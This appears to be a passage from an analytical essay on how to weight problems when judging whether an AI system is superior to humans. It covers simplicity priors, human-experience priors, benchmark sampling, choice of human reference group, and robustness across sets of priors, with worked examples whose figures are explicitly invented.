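They also describe ways of choosing that need no probabilities. *Maximin* scores each option by its worst possible result. *Minimax regret* scores it by the largest possible gap between its result and the best result available. Neither can rank agents over all computable environments. In one environment every agent gets zero reward forever, so every agent's worst result is 0. For any agent, there is an environment where it earns almost nothing and a different agent would have earned nearly the maximum, so every agent's largest gap is about 1.

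Both methods become useful once someone has narrowed the list to realistic environments. Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence might consist largely in the ability to draw up such a list, and they concede that "realistic" is then as vague as "intelligent" was. An evaluator who follows them still has to decide which problems count, but includes or excludes each problem instead of assigning it a weight.

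### Games nobody plays

Even with an agreed reference machine and a good case for Occam's razor, the environments with the most weight are a strange test of intelligence. One of Legg and Hutter's examples has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward whenever the agent switches from one to the other. Suppose a description of a week of family life needs 1,000 bits more than this game, which is surely an underestimate. The game then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times the weight of the week. Adding the weights of all the variations on the week barely narrows the gap, because each variation needs roughly the same long description of people, homes and jobs.

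Hibbard has a similar worry because all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score comes from a finite number of environments, whatever the reference machine. A few lucky moves at the start of a very simple environment may also count for more than good decisions in a very difficult one. He adds that Occam's razor favors the shorter of the answers that fit the facts, but the programs in the measure serve as questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably should get more weight.

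Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score under this prior. They expect people to handle extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some machine-learning algorithms might score about as well. This is awkward for a definition of superintelligence, because a modest program that scored well above people by mastering tiny games faster would count as superintelligent, even if it couldn't do everyday tasks such as planning a meal.

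People have taken a related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, in which they predict the next letter in a sequence. The test grades each sequence by a computable variant of K that also counts running time. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. Legg and Hutter describe the human results as intuitively reasonable, but the test only covers spotting patterns, and test-takers never have to act on anything.

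One defence of the tiny games is that an agent has to work out their rules from what it sees, since nobody tells it which environment it is in. That ability should carry over to environments that matter more. Legg and Hutter argue that only an agent that does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones can get a very high score. This argument is convincing near the top of the scale but less helpful in the middle, where people may well be, because two agents there can have similar scores for quite different reasons.

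Genewein and colleagues accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in ours. They suggest restricting the tasks to those of human interest, or changing the reference machine so that the things that matter in our world have shorter programs. They think the second option might mean, in practice, collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a system on it. Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, which makes short programs behave more like the physical world, where similar actions usually have similar results. He also sets a minimum program length so that a few tiny programs can't dominate, and a maximum so that the number of programs is finite.

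Both proposals make use of the dependence on a reference machine, but they give up some of the original independence because whoever chooses the machine must first look at our world. Hibbard accepts this and thinks the key to a useful measure is how its weights abstract from the world we know.

The simplicity prior, if left untuned, isn't tied to any species. An IQ score compares a person with a group, and Legg and Hutter reject that kind of scale for machines because the group's performance would keep changing as technology advanced. An agent's universal intelligence doesn't depend on how anyone else performs, and the weights would be the same for an agent that left Earth or took up an occupation no human has had. But the weights also don't depend on how often anyone meets a given problem. People spend years raising children, but that counts for far less of their score than the up-and-down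 game, which they have probably never played.

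## Estimating the prior from human experience

The main alternative is to weight problems by how often people meet them, or by how much they care about the result. Raising children then gets a large weight, while the up-and-down game gets almost none. This weighting is explicitly biased towards humans, but researchers can estimate it from records of what people do all day.

### Goertzel's two definitions

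In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel adapted the Legg-Hutter measure to agents like people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with a good deal of specialization. He allows weights other than 2^(−K) and weights environments and goals separately. In Legg and Hutter's version, rewards are part of the environment, so each environment has only one goal. Goertzel's version can pair the same environment with different goals, such as a kitchen with cooking dinner, mending a tap or keeping a toddler away from the stove.

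Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, writes the *pragmatic general intelligence* of an agent π as

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and stretches of time T. The weight of an environment is ν(μ), and the weight of a goal within that environment is γ(g, μ). V is the agent's expected total reward for pursuing the goal in that environment during T. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. For example, τ is 0 if the goal is to cook dinner and T is ten seconds.

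Suppose kitchens have a weight of 0.20, and cooking dinner has a weight of 0.50 among the goals people pursue in kitchens. Cooking dinner in a kitchen then has a weight of 0.10. A problem is a situation together with a measure of success, so the product ν · γ is a prior over problems. Splitting the prior in two makes it easier to estimate, because one set of records can show where people spend their days and another what they are trying to do there.

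*Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* also takes account of computing resources:

Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · η(Q) · V(π, μ, g, T) / Q

Here η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources on the problem, and the sum now runs over Q as well. An agent that expects a reward of 0.90 and always uses 10 units gets 0.09 for that problem. One that expects 0.60 and always uses 5 units gets 0.12 and ranks higher. But an agent that expects only 0.10 and always uses half a unit gets 0.20 and ranks above both. A definition of superintelligence probably shouldn't rank a system that uses few resources and nearly always fails above one that uses many and nearly always succeeds. Goertzel also mentions treating low resource use as a separate objective to balance against success. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) is closer to dividing reward by resources, since it measures how much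 economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy.

Neither formula specifies the weights. The 2010 paper describes a way to estimate both quantities by observing a real system in its real environment. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) had already proposed a more theoretical source for the weights, the *embodied communication prior*. It still favours simple goals and environments, but something counts as simple if members of a community of embodied agents can easily communicate it. Passing the salt is simple by this standard, because anyone at the table can ask for it by pointing, but it gets almost no weight under 2^(−K), for the same reason as the week of family life.

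In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe justify the choice of communication by arguing that human intelligence evolved largely because people had to deal with one another in surroundings they could all perceive and act on. That may be right, but ease of communication is only a proxy for how often a problem comes up. For example, sensing that a friend's cheerfulness is forced is a common problem, but it is hard to convey to anyone. They also admit that definitions of this kind always depend on who chooses the measure of complexity. They think the choice stops mattering for extremely complex things, but real intelligence works at a medium scale, where it does matter.

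### Human tasks as the standard

Other researchers assume a human prior without writing one down. In an endnote to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) define "general" as general "with respect to a distribution of tasks relevant to the real world". They say human intelligence is general in the same sense, and that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out generality over all possible tasks. Their distribution covers only cognitive tasks, so it includes telling a builder how to lay bricks but not laying them. They cite the Legg-Hutter measure as one way to formalize the idea, but consider it premature to commit to any formalization.

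Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defends the human standard at length. By then he accepted Yudkowsky's objection to his 2017 essay that real tasks are not spread evenly over all possible problems. He still thinks human intelligence is specialized, and now supports this with examples. People can quickly find a tour close to the shortest one on a small map of cities, but when the goal is the longest tour, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest city next. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively helpless in four.

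Chollet concludes that intelligence always has a scope, the range of tasks over which it works, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He objects to Legg and Hutter's universal scale partly on practical grounds, since he thinks human-relevant tasks are the only ones anyone can meaningfully assess at present. In his formalism, the evaluator gives each combination of a task and a level of skill a value of zero or more. Someone measuring human-like intelligence gives high values to skill at human tasks and zero to tasks outside human experience. This is nearly a prior over problems, except that the value also depends on the level of skill, so an evaluator can value a surgeon who succeeds 99 percent of the time far more than two who each succeed half the time.

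Over these tasks, Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and the amount of practice it has had. (He calls built-in knowledge "priors", which is another use of the word.) He doesn't measure skill itself because a developer with unlimited training data can get a system to any level of skill at a task known in advance. A system could therefore outscore people by a wide margin and still be unintelligent in Chollet's sense. The score seems to be a better guide than Chollet's measure to what a system can do now, but a worse guide to how it would handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

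Genewein and colleagues warn that a hard cut to tasks of human interest, such as giving zero probability to everything outside human experience, would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. They accept that a large trained network may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, since a more specialized system can beat it on anything narrower than the full set of computable environments. AIXI is guaranteed to outperform such systems eventually only as the set of tasks broadens.

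That loss matters mostly to theorists who want AIXI at the end of the scale. A hard cut also has a practical drawback, because it excludes every problem nobody thought to include. Soft weights leave some probability for such problems, and statistics can help decide how much.

### A thousand recorded problems

Suppose a random sample of people keep a diary for a day. They write down each problem they meet and what would count as solving it. The researchers then draw 1,000 entries at random. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

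The researchers next group the diary entries into types. They could count "get my daughter to eat breakfast" and "get my son to put his shoes on" as two types, or as one type, persuading a small child. The diaries don't determine which grouping to use. Suppose the researchers end up with 300 types.

The next step is to count the entries of each type. If 50 of the 1,000 entries are about persuading small children, that type gets a weight of 0.05. Types missing from the sample get a weight of zero, so a researcher who stopped here would make a hard cut by accident. The last step, *smoothing*, avoids this by moving some weight from the types in the sample to the missing ones.

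A standard way to decide how much probability to move to unseen types is the *Good-Turing estimate*, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine. It divides the number of types that appear exactly once by the number of entries. If 120 types appear once among 1,000 entries, the chance that the next entry is of a new type is about 120/1,000, or 12 percent. This works because the last entry drawn was of a new type if and only if its type appears once in the whole sample. The order was random, so each of the 1,000 entries was equally likely to come last, and 120 of them are the only entry of their type. The last entry therefore had a 12 percent chance of being of a new type, and the chance for the next entry is about the same.

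The simplest form of smoothing multiplies every observed weight by 0.88 and sets aside 0.12 for all unobserved problems. The weight on persuading small children, for example, drops from 0.05 to 0.044.

This limits how much the missing types can matter. Suppose a system has an advantage of 0.1115 over the observed types, as in the first worked example. The observed types now contribute 0.88 × 0.1115, or about 0.098. The missing types can add or subtract at most 0.12, so the true advantage lies between about −0.022 and 0.218. The system would lose its lead only if it trailed people by an average of about 0.82 on the missing types, which is hard to believe. Trailing by about 0.35 would halve the lead.

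The 12 percent depends on how finely the researchers group the entries. If they treat every entry as its own type, all 1,000 types appear once and the estimate is 100 percent. The estimate also doesn't show what the new types are. Most importantly, it holds only if the next problem comes from the same sort of people, leading the same sort of lives, as the first thousand. Diaries from January 2020 would have given a poor estimate of the problems people met that April, when many parents were trying to teach their children at home.

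### Frequency, time, money and stakes

Counting each diary entry once weights problems by how often they occur. If the researchers had instead phoned people at random moments and asked what they were doing, they would have caught long problems more often than short ones. They would then have weighted problems by the time spent on them, perhaps without noticing.

A hypothetical year with only four kinds of problem shows how much this can matter. The price is what someone else would charge to deal with the problem, and the loss is the damage if it goes wrong.

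| Problem | Times a year | Hours each | Price each | Loss each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a message | 2,000 | 0.05 | $1 | $5 |
| Cooking dinner | 300 | 1 | $15 | $10 |
| Filing a tax return | 1 | 10 | $300 | $2,000 |
| Judging whether a chest pain is an emergency | 1 | 0.5 | $100 | $100,000 |

Multiplying each of the last three columns by the number of times a year and dividing by the total gives three more sets of weights:

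| Problem | By frequency | By time | By price | By stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a message | 86.9% | 24.4% | 29.0% | 8.7% |
| Cooking dinner | 13.0% | 73.1% | 65.2% | 2.6% |
| Filing a tax return | 0.04% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Judging a chest pain | 0.04% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 87.0% |

Suppose a system's success rate is 0.10 above the human rate on the first three problems and 0.20 below it on chest pain. Its average advantage is about 0.100 when the problems are weighted by frequency, 0.100 by time, 0.096 by price and −0.161 by stakes. The system is therefore better than people under all of these weightings except stakes.

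Weighting problems by their stakes comes closest to what people care about, but stakes are the hardest to estimate. If the loss from misjudging a chest pain is $10,000 instead of $100,000, its weight falls from 87 to 40 percent and the system's advantage rises to −0.02. Rare disasters get much of the weight, and a thousand diary entries might include one or none. Prices are easier to find, but weighting by price gives little weight to what people do for each other without pay.

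Time is the most common compromise in research on work. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Wan, 2026) multiplies how often a task comes up by how long it takes each time. The frequencies come from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and the durations from language models' judgements about which of two tasks takes longer. Earlier studies had measured an occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI affects. Using the share of working time instead reshuffled 11 of the 25 occupations widely reported as most exposed, and shifted the top of the list from clerical work towards analytical roles.

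*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, adds up the same results in three ways, weighting tasks equally, by the human hours they take, and by their estimated price. More evaluations could usefully do this, since readers who reject one set of weights can then look at another.

### AI evaluations as samples of human problems

Anyone who builds a test of AI from human tasks samples from some human prior. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, samples by economic value. Its tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

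This leaves out unpaid activities and much paid work. *Joules-to-GDP* presents 83 more tasks that add 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks also take an expert longer, with a median of 4.0 hours compared with 2.34 for GDPval. But even four hours is short compared with the years people spend on some problems.

*LifeVal* (2026) divides consumer life into 148 categories of activity, starting from surveys of how people use their time. It estimates how valuable a digital "superassistant" would be for each activity instead of weighting activities by time, because time is often a poor proxy for value. For example, choosing health insurance is quick and rare but has large consequences, while sleep takes up a third of life and can't be delegated to an AI model.

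That makes sense for testing an assistant, but it is a poor way to estimate a human prior because the weights depend on what machines can do. Soothing a crying baby would presumably get a low weight because software can't pick the baby up. Failing at it would then hardly lower a machine's score, even though few things matter more to the parents while the baby is crying.

*JobBench* (2026) objects to economic weights as "a replacement story" and uses workers' preferences instead. Its 130 tasks, across 35 occupations, draw on a survey of more than 1,500 workers about which duties they would like AI to take over. But people may want to hand over the duties they care about least. If nurses would gladly give up paperwork but not patient care, for example, a test built this way would contain a lot of paperwork.

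Combining many evaluations doesn't necessarily produce a representative sample of human problems. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that agent development tends to centre on programming, while most human labour and economic value lie elsewhere. Smoothing can't correct this, because a Good-Turing estimate from a sample made up mostly of programming tasks gives only the chance that the next task in such a sample will be of a new type. It doesn't measure how much of human life the sample leaves out.

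### Problems that nobody writes down

Even perfect diaries would contain only the problems that people notice and can put into words. Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. It quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that we seem general to ourselves because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. Chollet finds the same bias in intelligence tests, which include only tasks that people can do, since a question nobody could answer would be pointless.

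People noticed some of the missing problems because machines could solve them. Yampolskiy lists predicting from a retinal image whether someone smokes and working out a password from the sound of typing. A diarist in 1990 would probably not have recorded either as something they had failed to do that day.

People also under-record problems whose answers nobody can check, and test builders have a strong reason to leave them out. An examiner can compare a financial report with an expert's, but has no reference answer for whether a friend should leave her husband. Checking is incomplete even for ordinary office work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examined cases from three public benchmarks for required parts of the work that the scoring didn't check. It classed each omission as a gap in the evaluation or a deliberate limit on its scope.

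The two kinds of omission probably bias the comparison in opposite directions. Leaving out problems whose answers can't be checked likely overstates how well machines do, because developers can train systems most easily on problems with checkable answers. Leaving out problems that people have never noticed overstates how well people do, since they mostly fail at such problems. The size of either effect is unknown, and collecting more diaries wouldn't reveal it.

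### Problems that come from human limits

Many entries in the diaries would exist only because of the limits of the people who wrote them. People write shopping lists because they forget things. They train successors because they retire and die, and they hold meetings because nobody can keep a whole project in their head. Ngo and colleagues list several such limits, including severely limited working memory, the brain's size and speed, and the fact that human achievements depend on people's ability to coordinate and learn collectively.

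Coordination makes up a large part of the catalogue of human work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* sorts O\*NET's job task descriptions into 18 activities and puts 603 tasks under coordination, which includes scheduling and passing work to the right person, compared with 212 under emergency response. The paper cautions that these counts aren't weights. Much of this scheduling exists only because people have to divide large jobs among themselves.

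Human limits also keep problems out of the records, because people rarely attempt anything that would take longer than a lifetime to learn. Yampolskiy suggests finding tasks beyond human reach by estimating how fast an average person learns a task and checking whether 120 years would be enough. He quotes LeCun's example of an operation that randomly rewires the million or so fibres of the optic nerve. The signals would still carry the same information, but LeCun is sure that nobody could learn to see as well with them, even if the operation were done in infancy.

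Weights estimated from human experience are appropriate for judging whether a system is better than people at the problems people have. They should include forgetting the milk, because that is part of human life. But they don't measure how much each problem matters to agents in general. Part of the advantage of a machine with perfect recall would come from remembering people's shopping, even though the machine never had a problem with forgetting.

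## What it takes to be superior to humans

Two people can agree on a human prior and on every success rate and still disagree about whether a system is superior to humans. One may require only a higher average success rate, while the other requires the system to do better on every problem. They may also be comparing the system with different humans.

### Ahead on average or ahead everywhere

The system in the four-class example is superior to people on average, scoring 0.8855 against their 0.774, but it does worse in the class of contests with equally able rivals.

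The strictest standard is dominance, which means being at least as good as humans on every problem and better on some. A system fails this standard if people do better on even one problem, however rare. It can also fail while being ahead in every class of problems, because its score in each class is an average. The system averages 0.95 at everyday planning, but it may plan some weeks worse than a parent would.

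There are standards in between. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives an agent two scores under a distribution of tasks. One is the ordinary average. The other, which he calls tail-robust, ignores a small share of the tasks, the ones the agent does worst on, and reports the level it reaches on all the rest. If every problem in a class has the success rate of its class, the example gives these levels:

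| Share of problems the evaluator may ignore | Human level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The system's lead is widest in the middle row, where the evaluator can ignore contests but not research, which people find hard. In the last row contests count too, and people do better. So the system ranks first if the evaluator tolerates poor results on one problem in 50, but people rank first if the evaluator tolerates them on only one in 200.

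### Problems on which nobody can do better

If a superintelligence had to be better than humans at everything, it would be impossible, because of games like tic-tac-toe. With a little practice, people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly and never lose, so the best any machine can do against such a player is draw.

Yudkowsky's scale of performance within a domain allows for this. A system is *optimal* if doing better is impossible, and *strongly superhuman* if it beats every human by a wide margin. It is *weakly superhuman* if it always beats most people and usually beats the best, *par-human* if it does about as well as most people, and *subhuman* if it does worse. On this scale, a superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, so at tic-tac-toe it only has to be optimal.

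Whether a problem has such a ceiling depends on how it is defined. Yudkowsky points out that a system trying hard to win a real match of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. A draw is the best result it can force only if the problem is restricted to legal moves. Similarly, a sum has only one right answer, but if the problem is to finish sums quickly, a computer can be billions of times faster than a person.

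The average is also capped at 1, so no system can have an advantage of more than 1 − 0.774 = 0.226 over the people in the example. If an evaluator required an advantage of 0.3, no system could qualify as superintelligent. It may be more informative to describe the system's advantage of 0.1115 as about half of the maximum possible.

The race to finish sums comes from *relative ability*, a wiki entry that has a longer version of the scale, with most of its examples taken from chess:

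| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Does nothing its human operators couldn't do | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but sometimes surprising | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Level with exceptional people | Chess just before 1996 |
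| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far ahead, and wins in ways that shock experts | Go in 2017, first signs |
| Optimal | Perfect | Checkers in 2007 |

The order isn't fixed. Perfect tic-tac-toe is optimal without being superhuman. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it plays far above the human level but occasionally makes a move that a master can see is wrong.

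### Which humans?

The formula for the advantage subtracts a single human score. Majumdar objects that "human" is an ill-defined standard, because people differ in their upbringing, education and access to tools, and nobody has specified how much time or equipment they should get. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

The choice of humans can change whether a system counts as superior. The table below uses the same weights and system as the example but compares the system with three sets of humans. The new numbers are also invented.

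| Class of problem | Weight | Median person | Best specialist | Organised group | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday planning | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Social judgement | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Technical research | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Contests with equally able rivals | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score | | 0.739 | 0.8975 | 0.9385 | 0.8855 |

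The system is 0.1465 ahead of the median person, 0.012 behind the specialists and 0.053 behind the groups. The specialist column probably combines scores from different people, such as the best planner and the best researcher. A system could therefore outscore every individual alive and still score below this composite.

Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They measure a group by the best that well-coordinated people, recruited from all of humanity, could achieve on the task, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. A system that matched experts on all tasks without surpassing them would fall between the two levels.

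To make the upper bar concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence would have to reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work in one year.

The date is there because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. A system that beat everyone in 2010 might not beat the same people with the tools of 2026. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

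This is a very high bar for research, but using a group instead of one person makes little difference for much of everyday life. Ten thousand experts with ten years to prepare would probably be no better than a parent at getting a particular child to eat breakfast this morning. When groups nearly always succeed, as they do at planning in the table, a system has almost no room to succeed more often. The time requirement helps here, because a system can be ten times faster even if it can't be more accurate. But nobody is going to assemble such a group and deny its members everything made after 2010, so an evaluator would have to guess how well it would do.

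Genewein and colleagues also describe a "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. This test doesn't require a fixed level of human technology. Chess programs had roughly reached this point by 2016, when teams of humans and computers were starting to lose to computers playing alone.

The test can be much harder to pass than a comparison of scores. Suppose that people join the system in the original four-class example. If the team gives each class of problem to whichever partner is better at it, people take over the contests and add 0.001 to the score. But suppose instead that both partners try every problem, their failures are independent, and they can always tell a right answer from a wrong one. The team then fails at planning only when both partners fail, which happens in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of cases.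 The team's total score is 0.960, about 0.075 above the system's own, so people could still add a lot even though they are worse than the system at 99 percent of the problems.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes a similar standard for beliefs and plans. It says that an agent that meets this standard relative to all of humanity, in all domains, is almost surely superintelligent. Such an agent can still be wrong, for example about the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But people shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 percent too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself.

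Genewein and colleagues keep the first bar as their working definition. They think the obsolescence test invites a misunderstanding, because even if people could add nothing to a powerful system's cognitive work, people would still be needed to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

### A prior that is too broad

These comparisons mean little if the prior covers the wrong problems. Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI*, for example, claims that AI was already smarter than any human in 2020, a conclusion that can follow when the prior covers all problems.

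Yampolskiy argues that one person can learn very little. People can't copy skills from one another, so nobody can combine the abilities of a surgeon, a translator and a chess champion. Programs can be combined, at least in theory, and the machines of 2020 could already translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. He argues that a single agent with all these abilities would outperform any person on average across all possible problem domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. He adds that a computer can run any algorithm a person uses, as well as some that people can't carry out.

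The last point is true only in principle, because someone has to write the algorithm down first, and in 2020 nobody had done that for much of what people do. The combined agent was also hypothetical.

The larger problem is that the result depends on how the average weights different problems. If all possible problems count equally, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that the combined agent and people tie. Yampolskiy replies that an agent that can choose among many algorithms escapes the theorems, but a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorems cover it too, as Wolpert's example of cross-validation showed. If simpler problems count for more, as in the Legg-Hutter measure, the combined agent might well beat people, but nobody has calculated the score of either.

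If Yampolskiy is right anyway, a machine built from the programs of 2020 would count as a superintelligence even though it couldn't run a household or a research laboratory. Similarly, a program that had only mastered tiny games might count as one under the simplicity prior.

### Is there a single scale at all?

Some philosophers doubt that any choice of weights would be good enough. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with weaknesses that few people have, sometimes within the same domain. For example, an image classifier can be reliable in a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They call this kind of intelligence "strange" and warn against drawing broad conclusions from single mistakes, just as we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence because they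 fall for optical illusions.

They describe almost exactly the kind of score defined here, and even allow for a formula that gives a low total to a system that is incompetent at something important. They object that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

The choice of weights matters less when abilities are strongly correlated. If systems that were good at planning were always good at research and social judgement as well, nearly all weightings would rank them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite evidence that such correlations are weak between species, and to some extent within them. When correlations are weak, a single score discards a lot of information, and the weights can determine who ranks first.

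Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion by formally defining general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He considers claims of general intelligence that leave these out to be undefined rather than false. This is an argument for stating the prior, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the categories of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence.

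They also predict that a general superintelligence is much less likely than what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls hyperintelligence, a category that includes "savant" systems with both superhuman strengths and serious weaknesses. They argue that as long as machines have a different architecture from ours, people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. This argument seems weaker than the rest of their case. A different architecture is a good reason to expect machines to be better at some things than at others, but they can still be above the human level at all of them. Chess programs, for example, work very differently from people, and that difference didn't keep human advice useful.

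*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also gives up on generality, and proposes replacing it with superhuman adaptable intelligence. This is the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly a system learns something new, so the system doesn't need to be good at a task already if it can become good at it.

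Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but ordinary computers play far better, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that with finite memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

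Like Chollet in 2017, they appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. They also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. They say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. They allow that a broad system could match the specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. The score treats such a collection as one agent, so their argument is mainly about how to build a superintelligence and gives no reason to stop comparing averages.

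Measuring speed also requires weighting the tasks. Suppose one system learns a new language in an hour and a new branch of mathematics in ten, while another takes ten hours for the language and one for the mathematics. Which one adapts faster depends on how much languages and mathematics count. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human domain to those with "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones, but they say they have not yet defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but it is the main question when comparing two systems that learn different things quickly.

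Another way to avoid averages is to hold a vote. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats each environment as a voter that favours whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. Simple majority voting can produce a cycle. If three environments rank three agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Arrow's impossibility theorem limits better voting rules. With finitely many voters, a rule can't both respect unanimous preferences and decide between each pair of options using only the votes about that pair, unless one voter, the dictator, determines every result. Here the voters are environments, so a dictator would mean judging intelligence by a single environment. Alexander shows that this doesn't work, because for any agent there is another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the first agent's moves in that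 environment and earns the same reward. With infinitely many environments, there are rules without a dictator. Each depends on an *ultrafilter*, which specifies in advance which sets of environments decide the result when they agree. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist but can't write one down. Even if they could, choosing one would be another way of deciding which environments count.

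### Ahead under every prior in a set

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is strongest against anyone who insists on one set of weights. A more cautious evaluator can accept Model X, Model Y, and every other weighting that seems reasonable, and call a system superior only if it scores higher than humans under all of them.

Economists have worked out this idea for choices under uncertainty. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) consider a decision maker who can't settle on a single prior and so has a set of them. Preferring option f to option g is "objectively rational" if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. The decision maker can then convince anyone who accepts the set that f is at least as good. These priors are beliefs about the state of the world, but the arithmetic is the same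 when the priors are weights for how much each problem counts.

Applied to agents, the rule for a set S of priors is:

A ranks at least as high as B if score(A, P) ≥ score(B, P) for every P in S.

A ranks strictly higher than B if it also scores higher under at least one of these priors. To judge whether A is superintelligent, the evaluator uses the chosen human benchmark as B and can also require A to beat it by a minimum margin under every prior.

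This rule produces a *partial order*. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. But A and B can't be ranked if A is ahead under one prior in S and B is ahead under another. For example, the system in the last section was ahead of people when problems were weighted by frequency, time or price, but behind when they were weighted by stakes. If S contains all four weightings, the system ranks neither above people nor below them.

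In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) study the same problem in rankings of countries. The Human Development Index, for example, averages achievements in health, education and income, and different weights could reverse some of its comparisons. Foster and colleagues call a comparison robust if no weights in a given set reverse it. One of their sets allows for limited doubt about an initial weighting. An evaluator can build S in the same way, by keeping a share 1 − ε of the human prior and letting a critic place the remaining share ε on any class of problem.

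In the four-class example, the system is 0.05 ahead at planning and social judgement, 0.50 ahead at research and 0.10 behind at contests. A hostile critic would put the whole share on contests, and a friendly one would put it on research:

| Share ε open to dispute | Lowest advantage | Highest advantage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 | System ahead |
| 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.209 | System ahead |
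| 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.306 | System ahead |
| 0.60 | −0.015 | 0.345 | No ranking |
| 1 | −0.100 | 0.500 | No ranking |

The system stays ahead until about 53 percent of the weight is in dispute. If Model X and Model Y both lie within that limit, the system is ahead under both, though the size of its lead can differ widely.

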